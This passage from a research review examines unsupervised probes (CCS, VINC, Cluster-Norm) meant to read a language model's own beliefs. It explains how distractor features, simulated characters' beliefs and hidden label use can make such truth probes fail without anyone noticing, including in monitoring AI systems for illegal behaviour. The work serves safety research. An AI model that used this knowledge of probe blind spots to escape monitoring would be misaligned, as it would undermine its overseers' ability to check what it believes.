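|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Combination, if all wordings of a question have the same added word | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |
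| Combination, if half the wordings have "Banana" and half "Shed" | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

If the added word is the same in every wording of a question, VINC picks the distractor, just as CRC-TPC does. If the word varies evenly among the wordings, averaging cancels it and VINC picks truth. If the word is chosen by coin toss for each wording, averaging cancels it only partially, and the variance and covariance terms add up to 9/k, where k is the number of wordings. VINC then needs at least ten wordings to pick truth without the invariance term, but only three with it.

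The researcher only needs to produce rewordings in which the added word happens to vary, and need not know that the word is a distractor. The penalty does not apply to distractors that stay the same across rewordings, such as the subject of a review or the opinion of a character in the prompt.

EleutherAI tested the method on the models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to make errors when the prompt contained "Bob". The probes trained on easy questions from Alice's prompts and had to rank answers to harder questions in Bob's. The test included VINC-S, which adds a fourth term for the distance between the average activations of labelled true and false statements. These are the average AUROCs over all layers, with a uniform template around the different wordings:

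| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |
| Difference between the labelled true and false averages | 0.630 |
| Best settings of VINC-S | 0.648 |

The best settings all included the variance term and left out negative covariance. Including negative covariance lowered performance when averaged over layers, which is awkward for the whole approach because that term expresses the consistency of a statement with its negation. EleutherAI found that invariance might help slightly, called all the effects small, and judged the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

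However, the experiment provides little evidence about removing distractors. Every training prompt contained Alice's name, so the name could not mislead the probe during training. The test measured whether a probe carried over to Bob's prompts, not whether rewordings suppress a strong distractor.

### Adding labels from easy questions

Canavan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of CCS and supervised training. They trained a probe to minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

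CCS loss on the hard questions + λ × supervised loss on labelled easy statements

The weight λ sets how much the labels count. The easy statements were comparisons of two numbers. CCS should find the concepts that are salient in the hard questions, and the labels should rule out those unrelated to truth.

The film-review example shows how this can fail even if truth has the same direction in both sets. Suppose easy statements have a component of 0.5 or −0.5 along the truth direction e₂ and zero along the distractor direction e₁, because they contain no added word. A probe with θ = 20e₁ + 20e₂ gives them scores of 10 and −10, so it classifies them all correctly and with near certainty. On the positive versions of the reviews, its score is 30z + 10t, which is always at least 20 away from zero. Both losses are therefore almost zero, even though the added word always determines the sign of the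 score on the reviews.

The labels make the probe use truth, but it can still respond to a distractor that never occurs in the easy statements. To train the probe to ignore "Banana" and "Shed", the researcher would have to add them to the easy statements, which requires knowing about them.

This would explain why the combined probe still followed political leaning and toxicity in the tests on political statements and online comments, since comparisons of numbers contain neither.

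When all or nearly all the training command sequences were safe, adding CCS lowered the AUROC on Llama 3.1 70B by at least 0.12 compared with using easy labels alone. Canavan and colleagues conclude that combinations like this one sometimes beat other approaches, but not reliably.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

These failures have a common cause, which one can set out as an argument:

1. Truth is not the only feature that satisfies the consistency conditions.
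2. A rule without labels receives only the activations and the structure of the dataset, such as which texts form a contrast pair or reword the same question.
3. If truth and a distractor play the same role in that information, the rule cannot tell which is which.
4. The rule therefore works only with an assumption that separates truth from the other features.

Every yes/no feature has a probe with zero loss, which supports the opening claim in theory, and the experiments with planted distractors support it in practice. Two datasets with identical pair differences illustrate why an assumption is needed. Truth lies along the second coordinate and the added word along the first in dataset A, and these positions are switched in dataset B.

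| Pair difference | Correct answer in A | Correct answer in B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | positive | positive |
| (3, −1) | negative | positive |
| (−3, 1) | positive | negative |
| (−3, −1) | negative | negative |

A rule that uses only the left column must return the same direction for both datasets. If it returns the first coordinate, it gets every question right in B and half of them in A. If it returns the second, the results are reversed. More data would not help, because the two datasets would still look the same.

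Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result earlier in research on image models. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, they studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind unlabeled images, such as an object's shape and position. They proved that this is impossible for arbitrary data, even if the factors are independent.

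Take two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Suppose a program generates images from two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. These factors can be mixed into u₁ and u₂, which are also independent and have the same distribution. A program could generate the same images from u₁ and u₂ by first undoing the mixing. But changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so a representation that separates one pair of factors mixes the other. In the words of Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the two models "look the same", because they produce the same images with the same probability. The theorem behind this example covers other distributions too.

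Farquhar and colleagues call their result analogous to the theorem. The theorem does not apply directly to contrast pairs, because it assumes that the learner sees only individual examples. A contrast pair also provides the information that two texts share a question and differ in truth. This rules out features with the same value in both texts, but not features that reverse along with truth.

Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Exploiting it requires an assumption built into the method and a matching assumption about the data. CRC-TPC, for instance, selects the direction with the greatest variance, which works if truth has the greatest variance in the dataset.

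A general assumption is enough if it is true, so the argument does not show that a researcher must know the confounds by name. The difficulty is finding out, without labels, whether the assumption is true.

### How many features behave like truth?

Collin Burns, the CCS paper's first author, proposed a way around the problem in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). He accepts that a probe may find what a human would say instead of what the model believes, but he expects a model to represent only a few such truth-like features consistently. On a random question, a model may benefit from working out whether a claim is true and whether a human would think so, but it would rarely benefit from working out what Bill Gates would think unless the prompt asks.

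If only a few features could be the model's own belief, one could list them all. Burns suggests finding one feature with a low CCS loss, then another with a low loss that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. He imagines that identifying the model's belief would then take 1 to 3 bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thinks that even if it took 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, most of the problem would be solved.

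Farquhar and colleagues disagree about how many features a probe could mistake for truth. Language models represent many features, and tracking what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and famous people hold to be true helps them predict internet text. Nobody has counted these features in a real model, so the dispute remains open. The number also depends on the data, since a model is less likely to represent political groups on arithmetic problems than on news articles.

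Listing the candidate features is also difficult. Roger trained successive CCS probes and found 20 perpendicular directions with almost the same accuracy, so counting directions can count one feature many times. Requiring the features to be uncorrelated avoids this but distorts the truth feature. If the first candidate is human belief and people are nearly always right, little of the truth feature remains on most questions, and noise could easily hide what does.

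Labels would make it easy to choose from the list. If half of the candidates give "yes" for a question, knowing the correct answer eliminates half of them, so ten well-chosen questions could reduce 1,024 candidates to one. But only a question that people get wrong can separate truth from human belief. Experts can label questions about common misconceptions, though nobody can label a question whose answer no human knows.

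Burns therefore suggests a test that needs no labels. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, the feature for human belief should give about 50/50, while the feature for the model's belief should strongly favor one answer. This would work where people know that they don't know the answer, but it fails where they are confidently wrong, because each feature then strongly favors an answer.

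There is also little reason to trust current probes' confidence as a sign of knowledge. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and compared how much each method's scores varied on the two kinds of text. Their measure is half the variance of the math scores divided by the variance of an equal mixture of both. It is 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the scores for political opinions all lie near the middle of the math scores.

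Every method that used no labels or only easy ones scored below 60% on Llama 3.1 70B, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. This was partly because some probes had learned to tell mathematics from politics.

Paul Christiano, who helped formulate the problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge, gave a different reason for optimism in a comment on Burns's post. If a model represents truth so simply that a linear probe can detect it, he does not expect other truth-like features to be a big problem, because detecting answers calculated to look true would take a more complicated probe. But he adds that supervised training with a preference for simple probes relies on much the same assumption. He thinks the main question is how simply the model represents truth, not whether the method uses labels.

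Simplicity is therefore another assumption of the kind the argument requires. It does not clearly favour truth over ordinary human belief, because a model trained on human text may represent both equally simply. Burns guesses that the truth-like feature in 2022 models may roughly correspond to what a human would say is true, without the model having a separate belief of its own.

### Why a character's belief passes every filter

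A simulated character's belief is harder to remove than "Banana" because it has most of the properties of truth. Let c = 1 if the character would answer a question with "positive" and c = −1 if she would answer with "negative". If she accepts a statement and rejects its negation, her belief contributes a term like c·v′ to the pair difference, for some direction v′. This term has the same form as t·v, the term that truth contributes.

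Whole-set normalization keeps this term for the same reason it keeps truth. The CCS loss is low along v′ if the model represents the belief strongly enough. Rewording the questions does not help, since a character with a settled opinion gives the same answer however a question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency conditions to have the same weakness, because the beliefs of any reasonably consistent agent would satisfy them.

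The methods that remove features have different problems:

- Cluster-Norm can remove the belief only if the pair means reveal what the character would answer. That is plausible when the prompt states her opinion. If the model has to work it out from the question, pair means that contain her answer may well contain the correct answer too.
- Concept erasure needs to know her answer to every training question. Even with these labels, erasing the belief of a character who is nearly always right would remove most of truth too.
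- Dropping the top component works only if her belief is stronger than truth and lies in a separate component. Two correlated features tend to share components, so the rule may remove part of both.

Labels on easy questions do not help either, because a sensible character also answers them correctly. She agrees, for example, that nine is larger than four. On such statements c = t, so the supervised loss does not favor a probe for truth over a probe for her belief.

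Nobody has shown conclusively that a probe learned a character's belief, because matching words can explain the results of the experiments that state Alice's opinion. But none of these methods can be relied on to stop a probe from learning such a belief.

One solution would be to find a consistency condition that truth satisfies but simulated characters violate. Real people contradict themselves and change their answers with the wording of a question, and a model that simulates them well might do the same. Burns hopes that enough such conditions together would rule out every feature except truth. The conditions would then supply the missing assumption, but someone would still have to show that only truth satisfies them all.

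### Where labels enter unnoticed

Studies of these methods call them unsupervised because no labels enter the training loss. But labels often influence the choices around the training.

Canavan et al. and Laurito et al. chose layers where probes had done well in earlier tests. EleutherAI reported results for the earliest layer at which validation AUROC came close to its maximum. All three ways of choosing a layer require knowing the correct answers.

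Choosing a layer by its probe's accuracy can substantially inflate the reported result. Suppose the probes in all 32 layers of a model are guessing, and their errors are independent. If a researcher tests them on 400 questions, flips any that score below 50% and reports the best, the result will be about 56% on average. The choice matters more when the layers really differ. If truth dominates in some layers and a distractor in others, choosing by accuracy selects the layers where the distractor is weak, although the unsupervised method was supposed to deal with the distractor without labels.

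Cluster-Norm requires the researcher to choose a minimum cluster size, a distance measure and a treatment for unclustered pairs. A researcher who tries several combinations and keeps the most accurate has used labels to decide which features to remove. EleutherAI likewise used labels when it identified the best VINC-S weights from their test results, so the AUROC of 0.648 is probably a little optimistic. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about the wording of the prompt, which greatly affects accuracy and which nobody knows how to choose in a principled way.

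In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and help the model predict one another. On a dataset about which of two replies is better, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256 examples. Knowing when to stop would have required correct labels, so they considered it unfair to report the peak accuracy.

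The same algorithm also relies on the structure of the dataset, using information about which labels are logically compatible. In its version of TruthfulQA, two answers to a question counted as compatible if both were in fact true or both were false. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this leaks the correct labels. If four contradictory answers are all false and the model identifies one of them as false, the compatibility rule reveals that the other three are false too.

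Researchers usually use labels to decide which end of the probe's output means "true". The software described in Laurito and colleagues' *CCS-Lib* paper does this with Platt scaling, which ordinarily fits a scale and an offset to labelled examples.

Labels are also needed to tell whether a method has worked. Without labels to calculate accuracy, researchers would not know that Cluster-Norm helped with random words but not with the professor's opinion. Someone with only unlabelled questions would not know which case theirs resembled.

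Layers and cluster settings chosen on a dataset with known answers may not work on other datasets. In research on images, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings and 50 random seeds each on seven datasets. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not reliably identify the good models without labels, even with settings that had worked on another dataset. It is unknown whether layers and cluster settings transfer better between sets of questions.

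Christiano suggests using whatever labels exist, since they can only make a method more likely to work. But he warns that if a method needs labels to perform well, one should probably assume it is overfitting, and so may fail on questions without labels.

### Why nobody would notice the failure

If a probe trained on questions that nobody can answer learns a distractor, the checks that are still possible may all fail to reveal it. The CCS loss is low, as it can be for any feature that reverses with the answer. Probes trained from different random seeds may agree because they all find the same strong direction. CCS and CRC-TPC may also agree, as they did in many of the experiments with planted distractors.

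Accuracy on easier questions can be just as misleading. A probe that has learned popular opinion would score very well on them, then give confident wrong answers to the questions that most people get wrong.

Canavan and colleagues found some failures of this sort only by using labels. Their probes did poorly on the command sequences even with balanced training data, which they attribute partly to salient features such as answer length. In the test with political opinions, bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct. The labels it assigned followed a clear and consistent pattern, as they would have if it had found the truth.

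They warn that in uses such as detecting illegal behaviour by an AI system, a failure may go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe. They recommend testing methods on datasets with the difficulties expected in use, such as strong distractors and very unequal numbers of true and false answers. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they caution that even a method that passes could meet difficulties in a real task that nobody thought to test for.
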